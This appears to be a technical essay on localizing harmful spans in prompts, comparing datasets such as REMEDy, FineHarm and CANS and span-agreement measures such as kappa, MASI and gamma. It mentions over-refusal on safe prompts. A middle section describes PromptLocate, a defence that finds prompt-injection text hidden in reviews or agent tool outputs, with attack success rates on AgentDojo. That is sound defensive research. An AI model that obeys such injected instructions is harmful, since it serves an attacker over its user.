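The strict and relaxed evaluations treat doubtful prompts differently. Strict evaluation requires a system to mark "kill an enemy in Counter-Strike", a phrase about a video game, even though the reference labels it harmless. Because span detection ignores labels, a system that flags the phrase as a violent act gets full credit, while one that correctly finds nothing harmful loses recall. Relaxed evaluation accepts an empty answer for such prompts. This is closer to harm localization, where a system has no reason to mark harmless words.

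Gemma's lead over the untrained Llama model shrinks from 0.20 under strict evaluation to 0.09 under relaxed evaluation. More than half of the lead under strict evaluation therefore depends on how the systems handle harmless text that looks dangerous. NuNER-Zero, a smaller model designed to extract spans, scores almost as high as Gemma under relaxed evaluation, which doesn't require it to mark such text.

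The gap is wider when the predicted label must also match. Gemma's strict F1 is then 0.77, compared with 0.44 for the untrained Llama. The models had the most trouble with "offensive language", and in about 45% of those errors the predicted label was "hateful or discriminatory act". HateXplain's annotators also disagreed about this distinction.

All the models in the table date from 2024, so these scores do not show what current models can do, with or without training on REMEDy.

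### Broader spans or a learned convention?

Piano and colleagues also tested the models on HateXplain, whose rationales come from different annotators with different instructions. They measured only recall. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the trained Gemma had a recall of 0.58, slightly below the untrained Llama-3.3-70B (0.62) and GPT-4o-mini (0.61). At a threshold of 0.1, Gemma's recall rose to 0.92, compared with 0.90 for Llama and 0.91 for GPT-4o-mini.

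The researchers conclude that their models locate the harm but mark broader spans. This is plausible, since HateXplain's rationales are often a single word or short phrase, while REMEDy asks for whole expressions. If the reference were "steal" and a model marked "steal from a church", the IoU would be 0.25, which is a miss at a threshold of 0.5 but a hit at 0.1.

Recall at 0.1 is a very lenient test. When the reference is one word, any span of up to ten words that includes it counts as a hit. A span covering an entire 23-word post, about the average length in HateXplain, would match any reference span of three words or more. Extra spans do not lower the score, because recall does not count them. The results show that the models usually marked something near the right words, but not how precisely. The paper does not report the lengths of the predicted spans, which would be more direct evidence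 for the researchers' explanation.

Alternatively, training on REMEDy may have taught Gemma more about where this dataset's annotators begin and end their spans than about recognising harm. The results at 0.1 fit this explanation, since boundaries hardly matter there and Gemma and the untrained models score almost the same. But Llama3.1-8b, trained on the same spans, beat both untrained models at both thresholds, with recalls of 0.70 and 0.95, and learning the annotators' boundaries does not easily explain that result on its own. The comparison also lacks scores for Gemma and Llama3.1-8b before training, so it cannot separate the effect of REMEDy from differences between the models.

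The two readings are compatible. If the first is right and Gemma deserves credit on HateXplain for marking spans in the right place but of the wrong length, the untrained models may deserve the same credit in the main results, on REMEDy. Their F1 of about 0.64 could partly reflect spans that were shorter than REMEDy's annotators preferred. Piano and colleagues give no REMEDy scores at a threshold of 0.1, so it is unclear how much of the trained models' lead would remain there.

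### Three examples in defence of the 0.5 threshold

The paper refers readers to an appendix for a "more extensive threshold sensitivity analysis". The appendix describes a manual inspection of matches with an IoU between 0.50 and 0.60 and gives three examples, which Piano and colleagues use to argue that a threshold of 0.60 would reject good predictions. It does not report scores recomputed at several thresholds, which such an analysis would normally include to show whether the models' results or ranking change.

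In the first example, the model marked a request for impolite commentary about women in business but left out a clause asking for a disrespectful tone. The researchers call this clause a stylistic suffix, but an annotator could see it as part of what makes the request harmful. The second example supports their case better, because the model marked a phrase about taking advantage of marginalised groups and omitted only "in a business setting".

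In the third example, which concerns a violent attack, the reference span describes one act, and the model's span continues into a second act at another place and time. The second act is just as harmful as the first, though Piano and colleagues describe the difference as extra context. If the reference does not mark the second act elsewhere, the annotators missed it, and the model's IoU is lower because its span is more complete. If the reference marks the second act in a separate span, which the table would not show, the disagreement is about whether the two acts belong in one span or two. Changing the threshold would not resolve either problem.

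The IoU values in these examples also depend on how the program counts words. The published figures of 0.57, 0.55 and 0.59 match a method that counts a repeated word in a span only once and treats "business" with and without a trailing comma as different words. Counting words by their position in the prompt would give 0.64, 0.56 and 0.54. The first prediction would then pass the 0.60 threshold that the example is meant to be evidence against.

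The paper is also inconsistent about whether an IoU of exactly 0.50 counts as a match. The main text requires a value above the threshold, while the appendix accepts 0.50. A's span would match B's only under the appendix's rule.

### What the harmless spans contribute

REMEDy's spans can be useful for training even if their boundaries are debatable. To test this, Piano and colleagues trained some models with labels for whole prompts only, others with malicious and target spans added, and a third group with harmless spans added as well. They then measured accuracy on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe prompts that look unsafe.

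| Model | Prompt labels only | With malicious and target spans | With harmless spans as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3b | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gemma2-9b | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Harmless spans made a large difference for two of the three models. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the paper's main results give the fully trained Gemma an accuracy of 0.75, not 0.82, on the same benchmark. Both figures are above the 0.68 Gemma reached with prompt labels alone. On the WildGuardMix test set, which contains both safe and unsafe prompts, models trained only on prompt labels did slightly better than fully trained ones.

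These tests score how a model classifies whole prompts. The results suggest that marking "kill the lights" as harmless helps a model avoid false alarms, but marking a shorter or longer span might have helped just as much.

### Agreement in other datasets with marked words

Few other datasets have human-checked labels for individual words in prompts, and those labels do not always identify harm. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduced XSB, a set of 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts that language models wrote and people filtered and corrected. Each prompt has "Focus" keywords, defined as words that may cause a model to refuse. The description of the annotation gives no agreement figure for these keywords.

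The researchers nevertheless used the keywords as ground truth to test three methods for finding the words that made Llama-3.1-8B refuse. The best method, SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a model's output, reached an accuracy of 0.82. The keywords are predictions of what might trigger a refusal, whereas SHAP estimates what did trigger one in a particular model, so either could be wrong when they differ.

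A project with limited resources can still measure agreement on spans. Only three of the six annotators for *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which covers toxic text other than prompts, were still available when the span work began. The paper reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55 for spans, close to the 0.56 for whether the text was toxic. The calculation gave partial credit for overlapping spans, and more credit when one span contained the other, as B's contains A's.

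*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) provides the closest thing to an agreement figure for prompts. One expert marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each of three test sets, and the paper compared these marks with labels from GPT-4o-mini. Kappa was 0.54 for AEGIS2.0, 0.55 for WildGuardMix and 0.44 for ToxicChat. Most disagreements were about boundaries. For example, the model marked "kill" where the expert marked "kill someone". The expert's choice would be correct under REMEDy's rule, so written rules might raise agreement. Because these values compare one person with one model, they do not measure how closely two people would agree.

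The reported accuracy of Islam and Surdeanu's detector also depended on which of these two sets of labels was used. On AEGIS2.0, its largest version had an F1 of 0.80 against the model-made labels for the full test set and 0.66 against the expert's labels for 50 prompts. The small sample may explain some of the gap, but the detector was also trained on labels from GPT-4o-mini, which gave it an advantage when the same model supplied the reference labels.

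## Labels made by rules, by language models or by inserting text

People marked or reviewed the spans in REMEDy, including those a language model had proposed. Other projects get their labels without asking anyone to mark each text. A program can apply a rule about parts of speech, a language model can choose the span, or researchers can insert the unwanted text and record where they put it.

These methods are cheap enough to use on tens of thousands of texts. They produce no visible disagreement because each text gets only one set of labels. But whoever writes the rule, instructs the model or designs the insertion still makes the choices that divided A, B and C, and makes them once for the whole dataset. A system that learns those choices can score very well.

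### Every content word in a harmful sentence

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, used a rule to build FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts paired with responses from language models. They wanted to train a monitor that reads a response as another model generates it and stops the output once it turns harmful. They therefore needed a label for every token of the response, but the dataset has no token labels for the prompts.

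First, a language model splits each response into sentences and labels each sentence harmful or harmless. The researchers then discard any response whose sentence labels contradict its overall label, such as a benign response that contains a harmful sentence. Finally, a program identifies the part of speech of each word in the harmful sentences and labels the content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) as harmful. Function words such as "the" and "on" count as harmless, as does every word in a harmless sentence. In harmful responses to harmful prompts, 33% of the words are labeled harmful.

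Li and colleagues justify the rule by observing that harmful intent is more closely tied to content words than to function words. That is plausible, but the rule includes no test of whether a particular noun or verb relates to the harm. The licence prompt is a single sentence, so the same procedure would label ten of its words harmful: "Translate", "cover", "letter", "French", "tell", "bypass", "licence", "check", "translation" and "software". Against this reference, B's span would have a precision of 0.63, because it contains three function words, and a recall of 0.50, because it leaves out "tell" and the words about the cover letter. If the user had put a full stop after "French", only six words would count as harmful, and the recall of B's span would rise to 0.83.

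The rule works better when the harmful material has sentences of its own. In one published example, a user asks in a numbered list for sorted numbers, a poem about the ocean, steps for hacking into someone's email and a breakfast recipe. Li and colleagues report that their labels mark the hacking passage in the response. This is mostly due to the sentence labels, since the part-of-speech rule only removes some of the words within the passage.

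The sentence labels also have problems. The researchers started with 29,564 benign responses and kept 16,245. They describe no other reason for discarding responses, so the language model apparently found a harmful sentence in about 45% of the responses that their sources had called benign. The researchers told the model to mark sentences that are "harmful or sensitive", which may explain part of this, because a safe answer can mention a sensitive subject. The test set comes from the responses they kept, so it contains fewer borderline cases than the original collection, which probably makes high scores easier to reach.

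### Choosing the labels that train the best monitor

Before settling on the part-of-speech rule, Li and colleagues tried three other ways of labelling tokens:

- **Direct:** every token takes the label of the whole response, so all tokens in a harmful response are harmful.
- **Likelihood difference:** two versions of one language model, a safety-trained one and an uncensored one, process the same harmful response. A token is harmful if the likelihoods that the two versions assign to it differ by a large margin, set at 0.5.
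- **Deletion:** GPT-4o-mini makes the response benign by deleting as few words as possible, and the deleted words are harmful.

The last two do attempt localization, but each has a weakness. If likelihood here means probability, a difference of 0.5 can occur only where one version assigns the token a probability of at least 0.5. A harmful noun with many possible substitutes would rarely meet this condition, but an opening such as "Sure" might, because a safety-trained model would have started with a refusal.

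Deletion is closer to what a human annotator does. In the instructions to GPT-4o-mini, one example turns "insurance fraud or property theft" into "insurance or property", which yields a short harmful span of the kind A would mark. But two of the four examples remove words from harmless sentences, including "request" from a polite refusal. A model that followed these examples would delete harmless words too, so the experiment's results may reflect these instructions more than deletion in general.

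The researchers checked the labels from these methods by hand and found none of them acceptable, but they do not report how many responses they read or how often they agreed with each other. They compare the four methods by training a monitor on each set of labels and measuring how well it recognised harmful responses.

| Labelling method | Precision on harmful responses | Recall on harmful responses | F1 averaged over harmful and benign responses |
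|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech rule | 97.4 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| Direct | 93.1 | 96.8 | 95.4 |
| Deletion | 92.8 | 91.0 | 92.8 |
| Likelihood difference | 81.8 | 99.2 | 89.9 |

Direct labelling, which doesn't try to find the harmful words, came second and beat both methods that do. This makes sense because the scores are all for whole responses. A monitor flags a response once it has judged a set number of tokens harmful (four, in the final versions), so it can stop the right responses while flagging the wrong words in them. Training on direct labels teaches it to judge the whole response from what it has read so far, which is the skill the scores measure.

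The comparison therefore supports using the part-of-speech rule to make training labels, but it doesn't show whether the labelled words are the harmful ones, because no person marked any words to compare them with. The rule labels only nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, so a monitor trained on its labels would stop at such words whether or not it had learned anything about harm. Li and colleagues' monitor does stop mostly at verbs and nouns, which they take as a sign that it attends to harmful actions and their objects, but the training labels alone could explain this.

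Even at classifying whole texts, the largest monitor scored much lower on other data. Its average F1 was 97.5 on FineHarm's test set and 70.1 on ToxicChat, where its F1 for harmful texts alone was 44.3. Some decline was likely because ToxicChat was collected and labelled differently. A localizer that scored 97 against FineHarm's word labels would have shown that it can find the sentences one language model judges harmful and tell content words from function words.

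### One span per response, chosen by a language model

*CANS* used a language model, GPT-5.6-sol, as its annotator. A classifier first gave each response a probability of being toxic. The researchers kept responses at 0.5 or above as toxic and those below 0.05 as non-toxic, and discarded the rest. GPT-5.6-sol then had to accept the classifier's label and copy exactly one unbroken span, word for word, from each remaining response.

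If a toxic response contains no toxic expression that stands out, the instructions require the model to choose "a meaningful contextual fragment" and record it as contextual. The model cannot answer that nothing in the response should be marked, or that two readings are equally good. Every response that isn't empty must have a span, including non-toxic responses, whose spans are used in a comparison method.

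The span type records some of the uncertainty, but the start and end positions do not. If someone later used only the positions as reference spans, a contextual fragment that the model picked because there was no better candidate would look the same as an unmistakable insult. If that fragment were the only reference span in a response, a system that marked nothing there might be right but would still have a recall of zero.

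Responses with several harms cause a different problem, because the model is not allowed to join separate fragments. Suppose a response contains two insults of three words each and the reference marks only the first. A system that finds both has a precision of 0.50. A system that finds only the first gets perfect scores, and one that finds only the second scores zero, although these last two did equally well. When the same expression occurs twice, the instructions tell the model to mark the first occurrence, so the reference repeats an error that participants found in Toxic Spans.

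Labelling a single span also leaves the usual question of where it should start and end. In one published example, the labelled span is "complete idiot". A system that had learned from Toxic Spans to mark single words would mark only "idiot", for a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.50.

The researchers used these spans to find out which neurons to adjust so that a model becomes less likely to produce the marked words, not to score localizers. One clear example of toxic wording per response may be enough for that purpose. After the adjustment, the share of test prompts that drew a toxic continuation from the model Qwen3-4B fell from 19.2% to 1.0%. This is good evidence that the spans contained enough toxic wording to guide the adjustment, but it doesn't show that they began and ended in the right places.

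Boundary conventions can vary even within one project. In the paper's experiments on false answers, the researchers marked true answers with long spans for Llama-3.1-8B and short ones for Qwen3-4B. The rate of false answers fell from 17.8% to 0.8% for Llama but only from 32.5% to 29.8% for Qwen. Other methods also achieved little on Qwen, so the choice of model probably explains much of the difference, but the span length changed too. The researchers acknowledge that a single span may not be enough for false answers and other complex behaviours.

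Labels made by language models can mark uncertain cases. The Qwen team (2025) built training labels for its Qwen3Guard classifiers by splitting the data in half and training two models on each half, one inclined to call texts unsafe and the other safe. Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on. If the two models in a pair disagreed about a text, the team labelled it "controversial". These labels apply to whole texts, but a project could do the same for spans by putting words on which two models disagree in a separate class.

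The scores depend heavily on how such borderline cases are counted. Qwen's largest classifier had an F1 of 91.4 on the Aegis benchmark and 68.9 on ToxicChat when controversial prompts were counted as unsafe, and 76.0 and 82.8 when they were counted as safe. The threshold for labelling a prompt unsafe evidently differs between the two benchmarks, both of which supplied prompts to REMEDy.

A high score against spans labeled by a language model shows that a system picks spans similar to those the model picked under its instructions. Researchers have to measure agreement with human judgment separately, as Islam and Surdeanu did with their expert's labels.

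### Inserted text with a known boundary

Researchers who insert text into a document know exactly where the inserted text starts and ends. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *PromptLocate* to study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that a language model will process, such as a product review. Their method, also called PromptLocate, tries to find the inserted text so that an investigator can trace its source or a program can remove it.

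PromptLocate first divides the text into segments, splitting it where neighbouring words differ strongly in meaning. It then uses a detector to find segments that contain an inserted instruction, testing them in progressively larger groups because a single segment often contains too little of the instruction to detect. Finally, it looks for segments that come after such an instruction and fit poorly with the remaining text.

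The main benchmark, OpenPromptInjection, has seven ordinary tasks, such as summarizing, correcting grammar and detecting spam. Each serves both as the user's task and as the inserted one, which gives 49 combinations. The researchers tested 100 samples of each combination for every attack. Precision and recall were between 0.95 and 1.00 for all seven existing attacks.

Jia and colleagues define precision as the fraction of words in the system's output that also appear in the inserted text, and recall as the reverse. Read literally, these definitions ignore the words' positions. In the licence prompt, "my" occurs in both requests. If B's span were the reference and a system marked A's span plus the "my" before "cover letter", its precision would be 1.00 by this definition and 0.80 by position. Ignoring position probably made little difference, because ROUGE-L, which takes word order into account,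 gave scores of 0.94 to 0.98. On the same measure, methods that look for the segments with the most influence on the model's answer scored between 0.21 and 0.78.

The results were more mixed on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools such as banking or messaging software, where the inserted text arrives in a tool's output. In the table, "attack success" is the model's score on the attacker's task, and "task score" is its score on the user's task.

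| Setting | Precision | Recall | Attack success before removal | Attack success after removal | Task score without attack | Task score under attack | Task score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Travel | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Slack | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Workspace | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

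In the Slack setting, the method had an average recall of 0.73, meaning it missed about a quarter of the inserted words, but removing the words it found cut attack success from 0.92 to 0.05. Jia and colleagues conclude that it found the critical parts of the inserted text and missed peripheral ones. Recall therefore understates how useful the method was against these attacks.

In Slack, the missed words still hurt performance on the user's own task. The attack had lowered the task score by 0.28, and removal restored only 0.09. In Travel, the attack caused the same loss and removal restored 0.26, even though the method deleted more clean text there. The researchers attribute the poor recovery in Slack to the method's low recall. The figures are consistent with this, although the settings also differ in their tasks and in how successful the attacks were. Whether 0.73 is good enough depends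 on whether the aim is to stop the attacker or to complete the user's task. Removing a marked span can also test human-made labels, though that has its own complications.

### Where text was added and which words are harmful

Inserting text gives an exact record of which words were added. It requires none of the annotators' three judgments, because a word belongs to the reference if it was inserted, whatever it means. In OpenPromptInjection, a request to check a message for spam is legitimate in one sample and counts as contamination in another. Most of the inserted instructions would be harmless if the user had written them. A system designed to find only harmful content would therefore do badly on this benchmark even if it located harm accurately, and a system could score 1.00 without being able to recognize harm.

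Even labels made by inserting text depend on a convention. Some attacks put connecting text between the original material and the inserted task, and Jia and colleagues count this text as part of the insertion. This choice is reasonable, and anyone can apply it consistently.

The same kind of convention would favour C's span in the licence prompt. If a researcher had made the prompt by using "and" to join "tell me how to bypass the licence check on my translation software" to "Translate my cover letter into French", the added request would be words 8 to 19, which is C's span. If "and" also counted, the reference would have 13 words, and the recall of A's span would fall to 0.31. A and B would lose recall for leaving out "tell me how to", although the researcher had never considered whether those words are harmful.

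The subject, style or purpose of a prompt also tends to change where inserted text begins or ends, and PromptLocate is designed to detect these changes. When Jia and colleagues removed the step that looks for text that fits poorly with its surroundings, the ROUGE-L score on one attack fell from 0.97 to 0.89. They also tested eight attacks designed to defeat the method, some of which blurred the boundary between inserted and original text. Scores on these attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.96, so the method does not depend on an obvious change at the boundary. But each attack still had to introduce a foreign instruction and divert the model from the user's task.

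The two requests in the licence prompt come from one person, who wants the model to carry out both, and neither diverts the model from the other. The second continues the subject of the first, since "translation software" relates to "Translate" and "my" refers to the same person in both. A system that searches for text that doesn't belong would therefore find few clues. The word "and" separates the two requests, but it would also separate two harmless ones.

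Jia and colleagues describe a similar limit for their own method. An attacker who wants a favourable book review to be classified as negative can add a complaint about the storyline without including any instruction. The researchers consider this addition difficult for any method to locate, because a genuine reviewer could have written the whole text. Whoever added the complaint could still supply an exact reference span, but a reader could not work out the boundary from the words.

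### Benchmarks that join two requests

An ideal benchmark for mixed prompts would join a benign request and a harmful one and record which words belong to each. Among these datasets, the closest is a small additional test in *PromptLocate*. *PromptLocate* inserted 100 prompts for each of two types of jailbreak (wording meant to get a model to answer a harmful request) from JailbreakBench into clean samples from OpenPromptInjection. ROUGE-L scores were 0.95 for one type and 0.96 for the other.

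This time the inserted text is harmful, so the result is more relevant to harm localization. However, the reference label covers the entire jailbreak prompt, including any wording that only disguises or introduces the request. The harmless part is text for the model to process, whereas in a mixed prompt it would be a second request from the same user. The result shows that PromptLocate can separate a jailbreak from unrelated material, but not whether it could find the harmful words inside the jailbreak.

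Chu and colleagues also combined harmful and harmless texts, but they measured whether safeguards detected the harm, not where they located it. FineHarm includes a true mixed prompt, a numbered list of four clearly separated requests about numbers, a poem, hacking and a recipe. But FineHarm labels the words of the response, so it has no reference span for the prompt.

A dataset can also vary the harmful element while keeping the task the same. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) contains 805 prompts in 115 sets. Each set has benign, malicious and dual-use versions of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. A language model wrote the versions, which were meant to match in specificity and complexity and differ only in how they present the user's intent. The annotations describe each dual-use prompt's plausible benign reading and risk of misuse.

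Someone could derive span labels from such a set by comparing the benign and malicious versions and marking the words that differ. Each prompt is written as a whole, so systems couldn't exploit a seam between original and inserted text. But the model may have reworded other parts of the prompt too, and the comparison would mark those changes as harmful. It would also treat the stated intent as the harmful idea, which settles the annotators' second judgment for them. For the knife-whittling request in Anthropic's constitution, the comparison would mark the closing clause and leave unmarked the words that specify what to withhold.

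## How agreement on spans is calculated

Researchers can use several formulas to calculate how closely two people's spans in the same text match. For A's and B's spans in the licence prompt, the usual formulas give values from 0 to 0.67.

### No fixed list of items

When annotators label whole prompts as safe or unsafe, each prompt is one item, and researchers can count the items on which the labels match. Span annotation has no fixed set of items, because each annotator decides how many spans to mark and where each begins and ends. The 19-word licence prompt contains 190 possible continuous spans (19 × 20 / 2), and an annotator may mark more than one.

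In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared people and language models at tasks such as marking translation errors. They consider Cohen's kappa inapplicable to such tasks because it requires a fixed set of units. Others use it anyway by treating each word, token or character as a unit, as the organisers of Toxic Spans did with characters. This provides a fixed set, but annotators who highlight a phrase don't decide on each letter separately.

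### Kappa and F1 over words

Kappa compares the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement expected by chance, P_e:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

A and B both marked four words, B alone marked another four, and neither marked the remaining 11. They agree on 15 of 19 words, so P_o is 0.789. If each had marked as many words as before but chosen them at random, both would mark a given word with probability 4/19 × 8/19, and neither would mark it with probability 15/19 × 11/19. These probabilities add up to a P_e of 0.546, so kappa is 0.54.

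Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead, with D_o for the observed amount and D_e for the amount expected by chance:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

Alpha is nearly equivalent to kappa when two annotators assign categories and no labels are missing. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, calls them mathematically equivalent. But over words, alpha for A and B is 0.53, slightly lower than kappa, because alpha pools the two annotators' marking rates and so does not adjust for B marking more than A.

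Pairwise F1, the F1 of one annotator's spans against the other's, needs no estimate of chance. It can be calculated from the words that both or only one of them marked:

F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + only A + only B) = 8 / (8 + 0 + 4) = 0.67.

Kappa and F1 over words both give credit for each shared word but none for a nearby word. Counting characters instead gives longer words more influence. With spaces and the full stop included, kappa for A and B falls to 0.49 and F1 to 0.64.

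F1 can also be calculated over whole spans. James describes exact matching as the usual practice, and under that rule A and B score zero. Kasner and colleagues give partial credit for overlap, but average it over spans, so a short span counts as much as a long one. Suppose A had also marked "Translate". A's precision against B would be 4/5, or 0.80, when counted over words. It would be 0.50 when averaged over spans, because one of A's two spans would overlap with nothing B marked.

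### Adding text that nobody marks

Suppose the user had pasted 100 harmless words of the cover letter into the prompt and neither A nor B had marked any of them. Their disagreement about "on my translation software" would be unchanged. F1 would stay at 0.67, but kappa would rise from 0.54 to 0.65.

With n for the number of words that neither annotator marked, kappa for this pair simplifies to

κ = 8n / (12n + 32).

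Kappa is 0.54 at n = 11 and 0.65 at n = 111, and as n grows it approaches 8/12, which is the F1. George Hripcsak and Adam Rothschild pointed out in 2005 that kappa approaches F1 when unmarked cases far outnumber marked ones. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, demonstrates this with 500 cases where kappa is 0.675 and F1 is 0.849. Increasing the number of cases that neither rater marked from 192 to almost 40,000 raises kappa almost to F1.

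Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues derived the same limit for medical scans in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* (2017). Radiologists list the lesions they find but not the places where they found nothing. Two radiologists read scans of 84 children. Both reported 173 of the lesions, and only one or the other reported another 76. Kappa was 0.789 if each child had 17 possible lesion sites, 0.815 with 95 and 0.820 in the limit. The researchers describe the limit as an upper bound on chance-corrected agreement and advise against using it where the number of possible findings is small, which is the case for a 19-word prompt.

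Larger units can hide disagreement altogether. When Carpentier and colleagues counted each child as one item, either with or without lesions, kappa rose to 0.919, because it no longer mattered which lesions the radiologists had reported. The equivalent for text is to count each sentence as one item. The licence prompt is one sentence, so A, B and C would agree perfectly.

The choice of unit matters less when annotators mark long passages. In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law*, Brena, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) had two law students mark passages such as rules and conclusions in ten tax opinions. The students' average agreement stayed at 0.65 when the passages were converted to whole sentences.

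### Comparing sets of words with MASI

Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, offers a way to compare two annotators' complete selections. MASI similarity is the IoU of the two sets multiplied by a weight:

- 1 if the sets are identical;
- 2/3 if one set contains the other;
- 1/3 if they overlap but each has something the other lacks;
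- 0 if they share nothing.

A's and B's spans have an IoU of 0.50, and B's contains A's, so their similarity is 0.50 × 2/3, or 0.33. If another annotator had marked "how to bypass the licence", that span would also have an IoU of 0.50 with A's, but each would include words that the other omits, so the similarity would be 0.50 × 1/3, or 0.17. MASI therefore gives a higher similarity to a longer or shorter version of the same span than to a shifted one. This suits disagreements like the one between A and B, who chose the same core and differed over how much to add.

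Researchers calculate alpha using 1 minus the MASI similarity as the distance between two annotations. D_o is the average distance between annotations of the same text, and D_e is the average distance between pairs of annotations drawn from the whole collection. A single text with two annotators is not enough, because both averages would come from the same pair.

If every pair of annotators in a large collection differed exactly as A and B do, D_o would be 0.67. If the sets contain the marked words themselves, sets from different prompts usually share few words, so D_e would be close to 1 and alpha close to 0.33. Kappa over words could be 0.54 or more for the same annotators.

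### Two versions of unitized alpha

Klaus Krippendorff, after whom alpha is named, also developed versions of it for annotators who choose their own units, a step he calls unitizing. Two of the versions in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua* (Krippendorff, 2014) can measure agreement on location alone.

The binary version, written |uα, compares marked and unmarked stretches by length. A and B differ on 4 of 19 words, so D_o is 0.21. For D_e, the formula pools their 12 marked and 26 unmarked words and pairs them at random, but subtracts the pairings of a span with itself:

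D_e = 2 × 26 × 12 / (38² − 4² − 8² − 26) = 0.47.

The result is 0.55, and 0.65 with the extra 100 words. Like kappa, it approaches F1 as unmarked text accumulates.

The other version, Uα, compares spans as wholes and ignores the text around them. The difference between two overlapping spans is the length they cover together minus the length they share, which is 8 − 4 = 4 for A and B. The expected difference is the average over every possible overlap as one span slides past the other. For spans of lengths a and b, it equals (a² + b²) / (a + b), or 6.67 here, so Uα is 1 − 4/6.67, or 0.40.

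Uα can be low when annotators mark the same text but divide it differently. If A marks "bypass the licence check" as one span and another annotator marks "bypass" and "the licence check" as two adjacent spans, they have chosen the same words, so their observed disagreement under |uα is zero. Yet their Uα is 0.38, lower than for A and B. In Krippendorff's numerical example, with nine units marked by two observers, Uα is the higher of the two measures, at 0.515 (ignoring the units' categories) compared with 0.337 for |uα.

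When a paper reports "unitized alpha" without a formula, the term could refer to either version or to an older one. Krippendorff proposed the earliest version in 1995 and later published a simplification, which he withdrew after a French research group found that it missed some differences.

Software settings can also change the result. Mathet (2016), in *Krippendorff's Alpha-reliabilities for Unitizing a Continuum*, explains that the program for these measures treats the last marked unit as the end of the text unless the user enters the text's full length. With the default setting, |uα for A and B would be 0.65 if the 100 harmless words came before the request, but would stay at 0.55 if they came after it, because the program would drop them. The program also rejects data in which one annotator's units overlap, so REMEDy's nested target spans would need a separate calculation.

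### Gamma: matching the spans first

Yann Mathet, Antoine Widlöcher and Jean-Philippe Métivier introduced the gamma measure in 2015. It finds the best matching between two annotators' spans, then calculates how badly the matched spans fit, which is called disorder. Gamma is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disorder to the disorder expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and can fall far below zero.

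When the spans have no categories, the standard positional cost of matching two of them is

((difference between starts + difference between ends) / (sum of their lengths))².

A's and B's spans start together and end four words apart, so matching them gives a disorder of (4/12)², or 0.11. Leaving a span unmatched gives a disorder of 1. A program estimates the expected disorder by generating random annotations modelled on the real ones, so gamma is not meaningful for a single pair of spans.

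Gamma gives credit to spans that are close together but share no words. Suppose one annotator marks "tell me how to" and another marks "bypass the licence check". The penalty is 1 for matching these spans and 2 for leaving both unmatched, so gamma treats them as a poor match rather than as unrelated. F1 and MASI are both zero for this pair, and word-level kappa is −0.27.

Whether such a pair deserves credit depends on why the annotators chose their spans, which the spans alone don't show.

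The table gives the values for A and B under the measures that need only one prompt.

| Measure | 19 words | 119 words | What earns partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, exact spans | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| MASI similarity | 0.33 | 0.33 | Shared words, with more credit if one span contains the other |
| Uα | 0.40 | 0.40 | Overlap between whole spans |
| Kappa over words | 0.54 | 0.65 | Each shared word |
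| \|uα | 0.55 | 0.65 | Each shared stretch of text |
| F1 over words | 0.67 | 0.67 | Each shared word |

### When an annotator marks nothing

An annotator who considers a prompt harmless marks no span. If the other annotator does mark one, F1, MASI and kappa for that prompt are all zero. If neither marks anything, they agree completely, but kappa is undefined, as is F1 without a special rule like the one in Toxic Spans. Researchers who use MASI must decide whether two empty sets count as identical.

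Gamma is undefined if either annotator marks nothing, so Kasner and colleagues had to leave such texts out of the gamma calculation. They scored these texts separately as 1 / (1 + k), where k is the number of spans the other annotator marked. Two empty annotations score 1. An empty annotation against a single span scores 0.50, whether that span covers one word or the entire prompt. The separate score still counts disagreements about whether a text contains anything to mark, which skipping those texts would leave out.

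The treatment of these texts also depends on whether researchers pool their counts or average over texts. Take three prompts:

1. A and B mark the licence prompt as before, for an F1 of 0.67.
2. Both mark the same single word, for an F1 of 1.
3. Neither marks anything, and the researchers score this as 1.

The average F1 is 0.89, or 0.83 without the third prompt. If the researchers instead add up the words from all three prompts before calculating F1, they get 10/14, or 0.71, with or without the third. Carpentier and colleagues show that this happens because pooling weights each case by the number of marks it received, so a case without marks has no weight. Adding more harmless prompts to a dataset can therefore raise the average without changing the pooled figure, even if the annotators agree no better on boundaries.

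### Should agreement on spans be corrected for chance?

Some researchers argue against reporting a chance-corrected figure when annotators set their own boundaries. Kappa depends on the number of items that neither annotator marked, and for spans that number depends on what researchers count as an item. If the items are the 190 possible spans in the licence prompt, A and B chose different ones, so kappa is −0.005, compared with 0.54 over words. Evans recounts Hripcsak and Rothschild's example of two raters marking parts of a document, where the number of possible parts is unknowable because raters divide the text differently.

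Brena and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the support links their annotators drew between passages. They compare only links that at least one annotator drew, which excludes any that both left out, so they do not report kappa.

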